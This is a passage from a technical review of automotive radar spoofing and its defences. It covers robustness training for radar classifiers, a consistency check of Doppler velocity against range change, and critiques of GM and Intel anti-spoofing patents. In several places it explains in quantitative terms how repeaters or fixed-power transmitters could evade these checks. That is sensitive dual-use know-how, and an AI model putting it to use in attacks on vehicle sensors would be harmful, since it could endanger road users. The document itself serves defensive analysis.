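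| ResNet-18 with | Indoor accuracy | Indoor mCE | Indoor RmCE | Water accuracy | Water mCE | Water RmCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 95.83% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 88.73% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial training | 94.79% | 0.73 | 0.29 | 87.17% | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Spectrogram augmentation | 95.83% | 0.70 | 0.37 | 90.94% | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Image augmentation | 96.88% | 0.80 | 1.19 | 87.50% | 0.99 | 1.08 |
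| All three | 93.75% | 0.79 | 0.51 | 88.44% | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Cadence-velocity input | 93.49% | 1.30 | 1.42 | 78.48% | 1.71 | 1.95 |

### How much the differences mean

The accuracy differences indoors are tiny. Zhou, Yu and colleagues do not state how they split the data, but every indoor accuracy they report is a multiple of 1/384 after rounding, which suggests a test set of 384 recordings. Czerkawski and colleagues tested on a quarter of the dataset, which would be 438 recordings. If the software works in batches of 64 or 128 and drops the incomplete last one, exactly 384 of those remain. On that count, standard training got 368 recordings right, adversarial training 364, and the full combination 360.

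So the adversarially trained network classified four fewer recordings correctly. Even if the two networks disagreed only on those four, a split that lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight, so the indoor result alone does not establish that adversarial training lowers accuracy. But accuracy also fell by 1.6 points on the water dataset, and Czerkawski and colleagues measured losses of 5 and 7 points on the indoor activities with other networks. Adversarial training probably does lower accuracy, though by an uncertain amount.

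In the water results, the samples are windows of 20 frames that overlap by half, so neighbouring samples share data. If windows from one recording ended up in both the training set and the test set, the accuracies are too high. The paper doesn't say whether the split prevented this.

The robustness gains are larger, but some of the augmentations resemble the test corruptions. Spectrogram augmentation masks stretches of time, and time masking is one of the nine corruptions. On that corruption its CE in the water dataset is 0.18, by far its best score. Excluding time masking raises its mean CE from 0.73 to 0.79, about the same as adversarial training's 0.80. Indoors, adversarial training does better, at 0.67 compared with 0.73 for spectrogram augmentation. Image augmentation has a similar advantage, because its contrast changes resemble a lower SNR. Its CE on that corruption is 0.20 indoors,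 but on dropped frames it does worse than no augmentation, at 1.20. The gains from adversarial training are better evidence of general robustness because, apart from the added noise, none of the corruptions looks much like a PGD perturbation.

Combining all the methods produced the lowest mCE in water, 0.68, and Zhou, Yu and colleagues recommend the combination as a good balance. Indoors, it did worse than either adversarial training or spectrogram augmentation alone, so the benefits don't necessarily add up. The combination also made more errors than the untreated baseline on time scaling, dropped frames and changed time resolution, with CEs of 1.23, 1.22 and 1.49.

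Maps of which cells most influenced each prediction showed that the baseline relied heavily on the background, and that it recognised floating people partly from how much of the spectrogram the background filled. With all three methods, the network relied more on the movement itself. This finding carries over to road radar more easily than the scores do, because a car radar network that has learnt the background of its training roads could fail in the same way on an unfamiliar street.

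None of these scores measures resistance to attack, because Zhou, Yu and colleagues used PGD only to create training data and report no accuracy under PGD. The last row of the table shows why robustness to attack and robustness to natural corruption need to be measured separately. The cadence-velocity diagram gave Czerkawski and colleagues their largest gain against PGD, but in the tests by Zhou, Yu and colleagues it increased errors under natural corruption by 30% indoors and 71% in water. The two versions of the diagram may differ, since Czerkawski and colleagues discard the phase and Zhou, Yu and colleagues describe theirs as losing no information. Still, the diagram relies on repeated motion, so it becomes less reliable when frames are missing or a swimmer's stroke is cut short, and PGD doesn't remove frames or shorten strokes.

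### Training with interference, ghosts and faulty sensors

Automotive radar researchers have mostly used simulated interference to train networks that clean up the signal before detection. *Resource-efficient Deep Neural Networks for Automotive Radar Interference Mitigation* (2022) adds simulated interference to real measurements and trains on 2,500 range-Doppler maps. The simulated interference looked similar to recorded interference, but the two were compared only by eye. *Estimating the Magnitude and Phase of Automotive Radar Signals* (2020) trains on 120,000 fully simulated samples, each with one to three interfering radars whose chirp slopes are between 0 and 1.5 times that of the victim radar.

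Such data contains very few false targets. An interfering chirp with a different slope from the radar's sweeps quickly through the receiver's band and raises the noise in many cells. An interfering chirp produces a sharp false target only if its beat frequency stays within one range cell, 25 kHz on the example radar, for the whole chirp. With a 1 GHz sweep, the two slopes must agree to within 0.0025%. If the simulation draws slopes uniformly between 0 and 1.5, that happens about once in 30,000 draws, or about four times in 120,000 samples, whereas a spoofer matches the slope every time.

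Multipath ghosts resemble false targets more closely, and they occur in real recordings. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Ghost Images in Automotive Radar* (2020) reports that a network trained on labelled ghosts found 56% of them, and that 53% of the detections it flagged were labelled ghosts. Some of the rest were unlabelled ghosts. Training with ghost labels also sharply reduced false detections of pedestrians and cyclists.

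Other experiments distort or drop inputs to networks that combine several sensors. *Robust Fusion of Object-Level V2X for Learned 3D Object Detection* (2026) combines a camera with position reports sent by other vehicles. Without noise in training, the detector's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell to 0.02 when the reports were very noisy. A radar-camera version trained with a little noise still scored 0.49 under the strongest noise. *RCBEVDet* (2024) randomly drops radar or camera inputs during training. After this training, its precision on cars fell by 0.9 to 10.4 points in three cases of radar failure. Dropping inputs prepares a network for a missing radar, which is easier to handle than a radar that reports nonexistent cars.

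A network can also seem robust to false radar data because it hardly uses the radar. *Selection, Not Fusion* (2026) added random false returns to the radar input of two networks that estimate depth from radar and camera. With two false returns for every true one, the error of one network, SemoDepth, rose by 1.4% and the other's by 33.6%. But removing the radar altogether raised SemoDepth's error by only 3.3%, compared with 155% for the other. Zhou, Wu and colleagues found that corrupting the radar harmed five fusion networks less than corrupting the camera, and attributed this partly to the networks' strong dependence on the camera.

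### Random distortions and an attacker who searches

The gap between the average and worst-case change in loss grows with the number of values an attacker can set. In the earlier spectrogram example, moving all 32,768 numbers in their worst directions raised the loss by 3.3. If the derivatives are all about the same size, changes in random directions mostly cancel, and the loss typically moves up or down by only 0.1 × 0.001 × √32,768, or 0.018. Training with random noise will therefore almost never expose the network to the change an attacker would find.

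Results on real spectrograms agree. Czerkawski and colleagues routinely added Gaussian noise as strong as the signal during training, but PGD still reduced the accuracy of both conventionally trained networks to zero. When they also trained on random time shifts, accuracy under PGD was 4% for Model A and 0% for Model B. The shifts made Model A more vulnerable to adversarial examples computed on the standard Model B, lowering its accuracy on them from 39% to 23%. Adding time shifts to adversarial training helped the larger Model A, raising its accuracy from 20% to 32% under PGD and from 79% to 90% on unaltered recordings. Model B's accuracy under PGD went from 40% to 35%, a difference that could be due to chance.

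Random training should work better against a radio transmitter, which controls far fewer values than the spectrogram contains. By the same calculation, the worst case exceeds a typical random case by a factor of 181 for the spectrogram, 16 for an attacker who sets the gain and phase of 128 chirps, and 2 for a single delayed copy with four free numbers. If each of a million training frames contained one random false target, every cell of the example radar's map would receive about 20 false targets.

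A false target can make CFAR miss a pedestrian only if it falls in one of the 16 reference cells around that pedestrian, and random placement among 51,000 cells does this about once in 3,200 frames. An attacker would aim for those cells, and an engineer could do the same in training by trying several placements near each labelled pedestrian and keeping the one with the highest loss. This is adversarial training over a few physical values. It needs no gradients, so CFAR's yes-or-no threshold would not prevent it, but no published radar experiment appears to have used it.

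## Comparing Doppler velocity with the change in range

A false target that copies a car's echo perfectly in one frame may still move in a way no car could. If its Doppler velocity is 10 m/s towards the radar, its range should shrink by half a metre every 50 milliseconds. This check requires only the list of detections the radar already produces.

### Two measurements of one velocity

Range rate and Doppler velocity agree for a real object because the same movement changes both the delay and the phase of its echo. *Measuring Range Rate*, a textbook chapter on airborne radar, calls Doppler generally the better measurement. Komissarov and Wool note in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar* (2021) that the timing and phase of a transmitted chirp are unrelated, so an attacker has to make the two measurements agree artificially.

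The crudest spoofers control only the timing of the signal. Komissarov and Wool describe earlier attacks that changed the apparent distance but not the velocity, and one that tried to fake a velocity by changing the distance from one interval to the next. They argue that even a simple comparison of Doppler velocity with the change in range inside the radar would defeat these attacks. A spoofer can also make the opposite error by changing the apparent velocity without a matching change in range. *Green Learning-Based Signal-Level Detection of RIS Spoofing Attacks in Vehicular ISAC Systems* (2026) models a panel of electronically controlled reflecting elements that shifts the apparent Doppler frequency.

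A device that receives the chirp and reflects it at a slightly different frequency changes both the measured distance and the measured velocity, but not in proportion. Vennam, Jain and colleagues call this the coupling problem in *mmSpoof*. On the example radar, a frequency shift of 3.30 MHz moves the target by 19.79 m and leaves its velocity unchanged, because the shift adds exactly 132 cycles of phase from one chirp to the next. A shift of 3.31 MHz moves the target only 6 cm more but adds 132.4 cycles, and the radar reads the extra 0.4 of a cycle as 19.5 m/s. An attacker who chooses the shift to set the distance therefore gets a more or less arbitrary velocity. A more careful attacker can make the two consistent, as Komissarov and Wool did in hardware.

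The two measurements are not fully independent, because motion also shifts the beat frequency slightly, which offsets the measured range. *Are Doppler Velocity Measurements Useful for Spinning Radar Odometry?* (2024) compares rising and falling chirps to extract this offset and calculates velocity from it. On the example radar, the offset is 3.1 cm at 10 m/s. At constant speed the offset is constant, so it doesn't affect the range rate. If a car brakes at 8 m/s², the changing offset would alter the measured range rate by only 0.025 m/s.

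### The range-rate residual

Suppose the radar detects a target in n frames, at times tᵢ and distances rᵢ. The least-squares line through these points has the slope

ρ = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)rᵢ / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²,

where t̄ is the mean of the times. This slope is the fitted range rate. The residual is

e = ρ − v̄,

where v̄ is the mean Doppler velocity over the same frames, and both velocities count as positive when the target recedes. The check flags the target if |e| exceeds a threshold γ.

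The choice of γ depends on how much e varies for a genuine target. If each distance has an independent error with standard deviation s, and the frames are an interval D apart, the variance of the fitted range rate is

Var(ρ) = s² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² = 12s² / (D² n(n² − 1)).

With s = 0.1 m and D = 50 ms, 11 frames give a sum of squares of 0.275 s² and a standard deviation of 0.1/√0.275, or 0.19 m/s. Five frames give 0.63 m/s. For long windows, the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the number of frames raised to the power 1.5, because a longer window has more points, spread over more time.

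Doppler velocity also has an error, with a standard deviation of 0.11 m/s if the radar reports only the nearest velocity cell and the cells are 0.38 m/s wide. This error doesn't average out for a target at constant speed, because the target stays in the same cell. In the table, the residual's standard deviation combines both errors, and γ is three times that standard deviation. This threshold would reject 0.3% of genuine targets if the errors were normally distributed.

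| Frames | Time span | Standard deviation of range rate | Threshold γ | Arbitrary velocities that pass | Distance travelled at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 s | 2.83 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 35% | 0.7 m |
| 5 | 0.2 s | 0.63 m/s | 1.9 m/s | 7.9% | 2.8 m |
| 11 | 0.5 s | 0.19 m/s | 0.66 m/s | 2.7% | 6.9 m |
| 21 | 1.0 s | 0.07 m/s | 0.39 m/s | 1.6% | 13.9 m |

The fifth column is for a spoofer, like the frequency-shifting reflector above, whose Doppler velocity is equally likely to fall anywhere in the radar's 48.7 m/s span. With two frames, the check catches about two thirds of these false targets. Small mismatches take more frames to detect. If a false target's Doppler velocity differs by 1 m/s from the velocity implied by its change in range, the check flags it 94% of the time with 11 frames but only 7% with five.

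Even a low rate of false rejection adds up, because the radar repeats the test for as long as it detects the target. At 0.3% per test, a real car tested in 20 separate half-second windows has a 5% chance of failing at least once. An engineer could require two failures in a row, but that would double the delay.

The choice of which Doppler velocity to compare with the fitted slope matters as much as the threshold. If a car brakes at 8 m/s², its speed changes by 4 m/s over half a second, and the fitted slope equals its speed in the middle of that window. The latest Doppler velocity differs from the slope by 2 m/s, three times the threshold, so a check that used it would reject a genuine car in an emergency stop. The mean Doppler velocity over the same window also equals the speed in the middle, so using the mean removes the difference. A sudden start still leaves a small error of at most about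 a tenth of the change in speed, or 0.15 m/s for a pedestrian who steps off at 1.5 m/s.

*Radar-Native Control Barrier Functions* (Mootz, Mojtahedi and Akhavian, 2026) gives an idea of how waiting for range measurements affects safety. In its simulations, a robot had to keep its distance from moving obstacles. Obstacles entered the robot's safety buffer in 2 of 508 encounters when it used Doppler velocity directly, and in 15 or 25, depending on the filter, when it estimated velocity from successive ranges. A vehicle that responds only to targets that have passed the check has a similar delay. It could instead brake gently for an unchecked target and brake hard once the target passes, but a spoofer could then cause some braking.

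The check also depends on fine range resolution. *Real-Time Symbol-Domain OFDM Radar in an OpenAirInterface 5G Base Station* (2026) describes a mobile-phone base station that also works as a radar, with range cells 2.44 m wide and an update every 160 milliseconds. A move of one cell between updates corresponds to 15.2 m/s, well above the 8.95 m/s that this radar can measure without ambiguity. Of the velocities calculated from range changes, 99.6% exceeded that limit, compared with 1.6% of the Doppler velocities. At this resolution, the two could only be checked coarsely for consistency. When the target turned round, the sign of its Doppler velocity and the slope of its range reversed together.

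### General Motors' velocity ratio

General Motors obtained a US patent in September 2024 for a version of the check that divides one velocity by the other. The patent, *Radar anti-spoofing system for identifying ghost objects created by reciprocity-based sensor spoofing*, covers an attack in which the spoofer's signal bounces off a real object before it reaches the victim. The delay then doesn't match the object's distance, and the Doppler frequency comes from aliasing in the receiver instead of from movement. The system works in the following steps.

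1. It groups the detections from all the car's radars with fuzzy c-means clustering, which lets each point belong partly to several clusters.
2. This produces far more clusters than there are objects, so it merges neighbours. In one version the minimum separation is 0.5 m along one horizontal axis and 1.0 m along the other.
3. It looks for clusters in the previous frame that lie within a set distance of each current cluster, and picks the one with the most similar SNR.
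4. It divides the length of the displacement between the two cluster centres by the time between frames, which gives the motion-based velocity.
5. It calculates the Doppler velocity, v = c·f_D/(2f₀), from the Doppler frequency f_D and the carrier frequency f₀.
6. It divides the motion-based velocity by the Doppler velocity, and declares the cluster a false target if the ratio is between 0 and 0.25 and a signal-strength measure is between 0 and 4.0.

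A ratio below 0.25 means that the target moves at less than a quarter of the speed its Doppler velocity implies, and the rule detects only this kind of mismatch. A spoofer who changes the distance but leaves the Doppler velocity near zero produces a very large ratio, so the rule classifies the target as real. The distance-only attacks that Komissarov and Wool describe would therefore pass if the victim and the spoofer were travelling at about the same speed. The formulas also give a sign to the Doppler velocity but not to the motion-based velocity, so, taken literally, half of all directions of travel produce a negative ratio and can never trigger the rule.

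Using two frames also makes the ratio noisy. With the same 50 ms interval and 0.1 m range error, suppose a false target stays in one place but has a Doppler velocity of 10 m/s. The rule flags it only if the measured displacement is under 12.5 cm, and range errors alone would push the displacement over that limit in 38% of frame pairs. Errors in angle are worse, because a 1° change in measured direction between frames makes a target 50 m away appear to move 87 cm sideways, or 17 m/s. All such errors add to the motion-based velocity and usually raise the ratio, which makes the false target look more genuine.

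For genuine objects, the range errors matter most at low speeds. A car approaching a stationary radar at 10 m/s covers 50 cm between frames, and its ratio would fall below 0.25 in about 0.4% of frame pairs. A pedestrian approaching at 1.5 m/s covers only 7.5 cm, which is less than the typical range error, and the ratio would fall below 0.25 in about 9% of pairs. Angle errors reduce both percentages, and the signal-strength condition protects some of the remaining targets.

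General Motors reports an average classification accuracy of 92.3% over 760 frames of simulated spoofing. Its patent doesn't include separate accuracies for false targets and genuine objects, or the number of each. If one object in ten were false, a system that classified every object as genuine would be 90% accurate.

### Intel's change of speed

Intel's method, described in the patent application *Range Doppler Consistency Check for Radar Ghost Target Detection* (Lesi, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021), treats a target as suspect if its velocity is exactly half that of another target. The system then changes the car's speed to test whether the suspect's range changes as predicted. The US patent office granted the patent in June 2024, according to *Wen-Ling M. Huang*, Patent Leaderboard's page about one of the inventors.

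The half comes from the distance a signal travels. When a car approaches by one metre, its echo has one metre less to travel on the way out and one metre less on the way back. A spoofer that generates its own chirps sends them only one way, so the path shortens by one metre instead of two. The radar converts phase to velocity on the assumption that every signal made the round trip, so it reports half the speed:

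v_measured = (λ/(4πT)) · (2πvT/λ) = v/2.

If the victim closes on the attacker's car at 10 m/s, the car's real echo has a Doppler velocity of 10 m/s, while the false target has a Doppler velocity of 5 m/s. The false target's velocity is halved only if the transmitter runs on its own clock and doesn't correct its phase. A device that receives the victim's chirp and sends it back delayed, such as the reflector that Vennam and colleagues built, produces a false target with the full velocity because the signal gains a Doppler shift on both legs of the journey.

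Genuine objects often meet the half-velocity condition too. When a car drives at 10 m/s, parked vehicles ahead close at 10 m/s, and a cyclist riding ahead in the same direction at 5 m/s (18 km/h) closes at half that speed. If the attacker keeps pace with the victim, both relative velocities are zero, so comparing them gives the system no information.

Changing speed creates the relative motion that the test needs. If the suspect's velocity has been roughly constant, the car makes the largest safe change of speed. Otherwise it ideally does the opposite of what the suspect is doing, braking if the suspect accelerates and accelerating if it slows down. The system then predicts the range step by step,

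r(k) = r(k − 1) + v(k)D,

from the last measured range, the suspect's velocity v(k) and the interval D between measurements. It confirms a false target if the measured range differs from the prediction by a threshold or more. Lesi and colleagues suggest a threshold of 5, 10 or 15 m for a target at 50 m, or one based on the radar's range noise.

Suppose the attacker drives ahead at the victim's speed and adjusts its timing to hold a false target at 50 m. The victim then slows by 5 m/s. The false target's Doppler velocity becomes 2.5 m/s, so after two seconds the predicted range is 55 m while the radar still measures 50 m. The 5 m difference just reaches the lowest suggested threshold. The prediction error is in effect the residual e added up over time. The least-squares check with 11 frames would detect the same 2.5 m/s mismatch within half a second of the relative motion starting.

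But if the attacker transmits at a fixed time offset, its signal's delay also changes over only one leg. The measured range then grows at 2.5 m/s as well and reaches 55 m, as predicted, so the false target passes the test. To catch it, the system would have to predict the range from the victim's own change of speed, which gives 60 m. Lesi and colleagues say in one place that the estimate is based on the car's altered speed and in another that it is based on Doppler measurements, so it isn't clear which they intend. A prediction based on the car's own speed also assumes that the vehicle ahead doesn't change speed in those two seconds. Lesi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who adjusts the timing during the manoeuvre may escape the test.

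The manoeuvre has drawbacks even when it works. A car that brakes whenever a cyclist rides at half its speed would annoy its passengers and endanger the traffic behind. Lesi and colleagues limit the system to manoeuvres that the vehicle's controller classifies as safe, but in dense traffic these may be too small to produce a clear result.

### Published tests

Neither document is a peer-reviewed trial. Patent examiners judge whether an invention is new and adequately described, but don't measure detection rates. General Motors reports one accuracy figure from a simulation. Lesi and colleagues plot velocity and range to illustrate their method but report no detection or false-rejection rates.

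The idea is older than either patent. In an attack on military radars called range-gate pull-off, a jammer returns a copy of the radar's pulse and gradually increases the delay, so that the radar follows the copy away from the real target. *Anti-vessel end-guidance radar ECCM against deception jamming of range gate pull off* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2009) uses the velocity of the tracking window as one of several signs of such jamming. *Research on the Effect of Range Gate Pull-Off Jamming* (Shi, Luo and Wang, 2012) proposes testing how the frequency shift of the echo varies. *Mitigation of Radar Range Deception Jamming Using Random Finite Sets* (2024) simulates pull-off attacks against targets that fly straight or make 3 g turns, but it defends against them with a tracking algorithm, not by comparing Doppler velocity with the change in range.

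These methods protect radars that track a single ship or aircraft, a much easier setting than a street with dozens of reflecting objects a few metres apart. No published trial appears to have tested the comparison on an automotive radar against a working spoofer and measured both the attacks detected and the genuine targets lost.

### Genuine targets that look inconsistent

**Crossing pedestrians.** A pedestrian who crosses 20 m in front of a stationary car at 1.5 m/s has almost no radial velocity. For a second on either side of the midpoint, both the range rate and the Doppler velocity stay below about 0.11 m/s, so the residual is small and the pedestrian passes the check. A ratio is unreliable here because it divides by a number close to zero. General Motors' rule happens to accept the pedestrian, because the full sideways speed is in the numerator and the ratio exceeds 13. A rule that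 rejected every ratio far from 1 would discard the pedestrian.

A defence also cannot require a minimum Doppler velocity for a target to be accepted as real. *AevaScenes* (2026) includes a detector that relies on Doppler velocity measurements from an FMCW lidar. The detector found almost no pedestrians because their returns were sparse and often below its velocity threshold.

Missed detections are a bigger problem for the residual. The example radar detects a pedestrian at 100 m in 28% of frames, or about three of 11. With three detections spread over half a second, the standard deviation of the fitted range rate is typically 0.43 m/s instead of 0.19 m/s. A fixed threshold of 0.66 m/s would then reject about 13% of genuine pedestrians, compared with 0.3% of targets detected in every frame. The threshold therefore has to be wider when detections are missing, which lets an attacker imitating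 a faint target pass the check with a larger mismatch between Doppler velocity and range rate.

A car that takes a bend of 10 m radius at 5 m/s rotates at 0.5 radians per second. Seen from the side, the two ends of a 4.5 m long car differ in Doppler velocity by 2.25 m/s. This spread is a source of error for the range-rate check. *Ghost Target Identification by Analysis of the Doppler Distribution in Automotive Scenarios* (Roos, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2017) uses the distribution of Doppler velocities over a vehicle to recognise multipath ghosts.

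Each reflecting part still has a range rate equal to its own Doppler velocity. But when the strongest echo jumps from one part to another, such as from the rear corner to a wheel arch, the measured range changes even though nothing moved that far. A 1 m jump halfway through an 11-frame window changes the fitted range rate by 2.7 m/s, and a 25 cm jump is enough to exceed the threshold. The assumed range error of 0.1 m is therefore optimistic for a large vehicle, whose reflections can be metres apart.

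The top of a rolling wheel moves forward at twice the speed of the car, while the point touching the road is stationary. The wheels of a car approaching the radar at 10 m/s can therefore produce Doppler velocities from 0 to 20 m/s, although their range decreases at 10 m/s. A check that compares Doppler velocity with the change in range at single points would reject many of these real echoes.

Legs have the same effect. If a walker's foot is on the ground for 60% of each step cycle, it must average 2.5 times walking speed as it swings forward. At a walking speed of 1.5 m/s, that gives a residual of about 2.3 m/s. If the foot's speed rises and falls like half a sine wave, it peaks at 3.9 times walking speed, which lowers General Motors' ratio to 0.25. Taking the median Doppler velocity of all the points on an object reduces the problem, but doesn't help if a distant pedestrian appears as a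 single point.

**Aliased Doppler.** The example radar can't distinguish velocities 48.7 m/s apart. Two cars approaching each other, each travelling at 50 km/h, close at 27.8 m/s. This exceeds the radar's limit of 24.3 m/s, so it reports the oncoming car as receding at 20.9 m/s. The residual is then 48.7 m/s, even though the car is real. The check can avoid this by adding or subtracting multiples of 48.7 m/s until the residual is as close to zero as possible. The pass rates in the table above include this correction.

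Many radars resolve the velocity ambiguity before any check runs, and they may use the change in range to do so. According to *Adaptive velocity ambiguity resolution algorithm based on gradient descent*, many classical methods depend on the rate of change of distance and become unreliable when the distance is inaccurate. A Doppler velocity corrected this way is no longer independent of the range, so an engineer should run the check on the original velocity or resolve the ambiguity by another method, such as varying the interval between chirps.

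The fit assumes that all the distances belong to one object, so badly matched clusters can make a target fail the check. If the software uses a neighbouring object's detection, 1 m farther away, in the last of 11 frames, the fitted range rate changes by 0.9 m/s, and the target fails. The same mistake in the middle frame would not change the fitted rate. Measuring how far each point lies from the fitted line and leaving out the farthest one would prevent many of these failures.

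When General Motors' two-frame rule matches a detection to the wrong object, the result depends on where that object is. A match with something a metre away adds 20 m/s to the motion-based velocity and can make a false target look real. The error is dangerous for road users when the rule matches a moving car to a stationary object near the car's current position, such as a signpost it is passing. The displacement is then close to zero while the Doppler velocity is high, so the ratio test marks a real car as false unless its signal-strength measure is above 4.0.

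## Signal strength and radar cross-section as plausibility tests

An attacker who gives a false target a consistent range and Doppler velocity must also choose its signal strength. A real echo's power depends on the object's distance and radar cross-section (RCS), so a radar that measures power and distance can calculate the RCS the object must have. A plausibility test compares this value with the RCS of real cars and people, or checks whether it stays constant as the distance changes.

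### Apparent RCS

Solving the two-way radar equation for σ, with R̂ as the range the radar measures, gives the apparent RCS:

σ̂ = (4π)³ R̂⁴ Pᵣ / (Pₜ Gₜ Gᵣ λ²).

For the example radar, in decibels, this becomes

σ̂ = SNR + 40 log₁₀ R̂ − 107.

A car with a radar cross-section (RCS) of 1 m², or 0 dBsm, has an SNR of 39 dB at 50 m. If an attacker delays an equally strong signal so that it seems to come from 100 m, the apparent RCS rises by 40 log₁₀ 2, or about 12 dB, to 12 dBsm (16 m²).

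A single frame gives only a rough estimate of an object's RCS. Under the fluctuation model used earlier to calculate detection probability, the apparent RCS of a real object varies from frame to frame with a standard deviation of 5.6 dB. Averaging 20 independent frames (one second of data) reduces the standard deviation to 1.2 dB.

### How power changes with distance

When the distance to the radar halves, a real object's echo gains 12 dB, but a spoofer that generates its own chirps at a fixed power gains only 6 dB because its signal travels one way.

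A repeater amplifies the victim's chirp by a fixed factor and sends it back. When the distance halves, it receives 6 dB more power and therefore transmits 6 dB more, and the shorter return path adds another 6 dB. The total is 12 dB, as for a real object. If g is the amplifier's gain and Gₐ the gain of each of its two antennas, the repeater returns as much power as an object with an RCS of

σ = g Gₐ² λ²/(4π).

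At 77 GHz, λ²/(4π) is −59 dBsm, so a repeater with two 20 dB antennas needs only 19 dB of amplification to imitate a 1 m² object. Backscatter tags, such as the one in Lazaro, Porcel and colleagues (2022), *Automotive FMCW radar spoofing device based on a low-cost backscatter tag*, also return a share of the power they receive, and with enough gain they can imitate a car's RCS.

The repeater's weakness is that its received power depends on its actual distance D, while the radar calculates RCS from the false target's range. If the repeater adds 20 m to the range, the apparent RCS is too high by a factor of ((D + 20)/D)⁴. As the cars get closer and D falls from 40 m to 20 m, this error rises from 7 dB to 12 dB, so the apparent RCS drifts upwards by 5 dB.

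The table shows the change in apparent RCS relative to its value at 40 m.

| Distance to the source | Real object | Fixed-power transmitter, false target at its own position | Fixed-power transmitter, false target 20 m behind it | Repeater, false target 20 m behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 0 dB | +6.0 dB | +2.9 dB | −3.2 dB |
| 40 m | 0 dB | 0 dB | 0 dB | 0 dB |
| 20 m | 0 dB | −6.0 dB | −1.0 dB | +5.0 dB |
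| 10 m | 0 dB | −12.0 dB | 0.0 dB | +12.0 dB |

In the fourth column, the apparent RCS of a fixed-power transmitter stays within 1 dB between 40 m and 10 m, which makes the transmitter harder to detect than the repeater. Its received power rises too slowly as it approaches, but the 20 m offset inflates its apparent RCS, and the two errors nearly cancel. A test that checks only for the 6 dB law would miss this transmitter.

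### Intel's random power pattern

Intel, in another patent application, avoids relying on distance alone by varying the radar's own power in a random pattern.

*Signal-to-Noise Ratio Range Consistency Check for Radar Ghost Target Detection* (Wang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that reads each target's SNR and range over the car's internal network and controls the radar's transmitted power.

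1. The monitor generates a random sequence, for example from thermal noise in the radar's components.
2. It turns the sequence into a pattern of transmitted power, within an upper and a lower limit.
3. The radar transmits with this pattern while the monitor collects SNRs and ranges.
4. The monitor tags a target as false if its SNR at the measured range departs from what the pattern predicts.

When the radar varies its transmit power in a random pattern, the strength of a real echo rises and falls with it. A spoofer with its own power supply keeps its signal strength unchanged because the attacker doesn't know the pattern. In one version of this test, the monitor first changes the power once and starts the random pattern only if some target's SNR is 20 dB away from its expected value.

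Wang and colleagues assume an attacker with the same power and antenna gain as the victim. Dividing their two SNR formulas shows that the attacker's signal is then stronger than a real echo by a factor of 4πR²/σ. For their example of a 12 dBsm car, the excess is an obvious 33 dB at 50 m. An attacker can remove this excess by reducing the power by 33 dB, and the defender then has to rely on the power pattern.

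With the 20 dB threshold, that first step makes real objects harder to detect. When the radar changes its power, a steady transmitter's SNR differs from the expected value by exactly that change, so the change must be at least 20 dB to reach the threshold. A 20 dB cut lowers the example radar's chance of detecting the pedestrian at 50 m from 92% to 0.5%, and its chance of detecting the car to 76%. The radar would have to mix these low-power frames with full-power ones.

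Smaller changes in transmitted power take longer to test. Suppose the radar switches at random between two power levels 6 dB apart and fits each target's SNR against the transmitted power, both in decibels. The slope should be 1 for a real echo and 0 for a steady transmitter. If the fluctuations are independent and the slope threshold is 0.5, the test would reject about 11% of genuine targets after one second and 0.4% after five. In the low-power frames, the chance of detecting the pedestrian would be 71%.

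A fixed-gain repeater passes the test automatically, because it amplifies whatever power it receives and so copies the pattern. Wang and colleagues illustrate their method with curves of SNR against range rather than measured detection rates.

### General Motors' SNR-distance ratio

General Motors' method looks at how apparent RCS changes between time steps. The patent application *Radar Anti-Spoofing Systems for an Autonomous Vehicle That Identify Ghost Vehicles* (2023) defines

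c = SNR · d_M⁴ = A(d_M/d_T)⁴,

where d_M is the measured distance, d_T the true distance to the source of the signal, and A a constant. Apart from a constant factor, c is the apparent RCS. The SNR-distance ratio is

γ = c(t + 1)/c(t).

For a real object, d_M and d_T are nearly equal and γ is about 1. If a spoofer stays at a constant distance while its false target approaches, d_M shrinks but d_T does not, so γ falls below 1. The formula assumes that the spoofer's signal weakens with the fourth power of distance, which fits a repeater but not a fixed-power transmitter.

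A particle filter smooths the ratio by keeping many weighted guesses of the target's position, velocity and γ, and updating the weights with each measurement. When too few guesses carry most of the weight, it draws a new set. The system then averages γ over the guesses and classifies the target as false if the average is 0.98 or less.

At 20 frames a second, γ falls to 0.98 only if the false target gets 0.5% closer each frame, or about 10% closer each second. At a distance of 50 m, that is a closing speed of 5 m/s. A slower false target passes the test, and one closing at 10 m/s has a γ of 0.96.

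Both values are much smaller than normal fluctuation. If the strengths in two frames are independent, the raw ratio for a genuine target is below 0.98 in 49.5% of pairs, so the filter has to average over many frames. A straight-line fit to two seconds of data would separate the 10 m/s false target from a constant RCS by about three standard deviations, but the target would have moved 20 m by then.

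The rule also detects change in only one direction. If a repeater and a false target 20 m behind it approach together, γ is above 1 and the false target passes. The application's claims include a second method that could respond to drift in either direction. It adds an SNR deviation factor to a Kalman filter, calculates a spoofing measure from the filter's uncertainty and the target's distance, and divides the measure's standard deviation over a time window by its mean. A high ratio indicates a false target, though a genuine target with an erratic echo could also raise the ratio.

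### The adjusted SNR measure

The method in US 12,092,733, the patent with the velocity ratio, flags a target only if an "adjusted SNR measure" is also between 0 and 4.0. General Motors describes this measure in the text as SNR divided by range, but the formula appears to square the range. The company's published application contains the same wording and formula.

Neither definition fits the radar equation. SNR falls with the fourth power of range, so multiplying it by R⁴ removes the effect of distance. Dividing by range makes the dependence stronger, as the table shows for the example radar.

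| Measure | Change for a real object when its distance halves | Distance beyond which a 1 m² car is below 4.0 | Distance beyond which a pedestrian is below 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNR/R | +15 dB | 104 m | 52 m |
| SNR/R² | +18 dB | 48 m | 27 m |
| SNR × R⁴ | 0 dB | — | — |

If the SNR is in decibels, the first definition puts the limits at 15 m for the car and 12 m for the pedestrian. General Motors chose its thresholds by statistical analysis of its own data, so the exact distances would differ on its radar, but the power law is wrong on any radar. The measure is low for any faint or distant target, real or false, and an attacker can raise it above 4.0 by transmitting more power. The rule therefore has to rely mainly on the velocity ratio.

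### Measured RCS of cars and pedestrians

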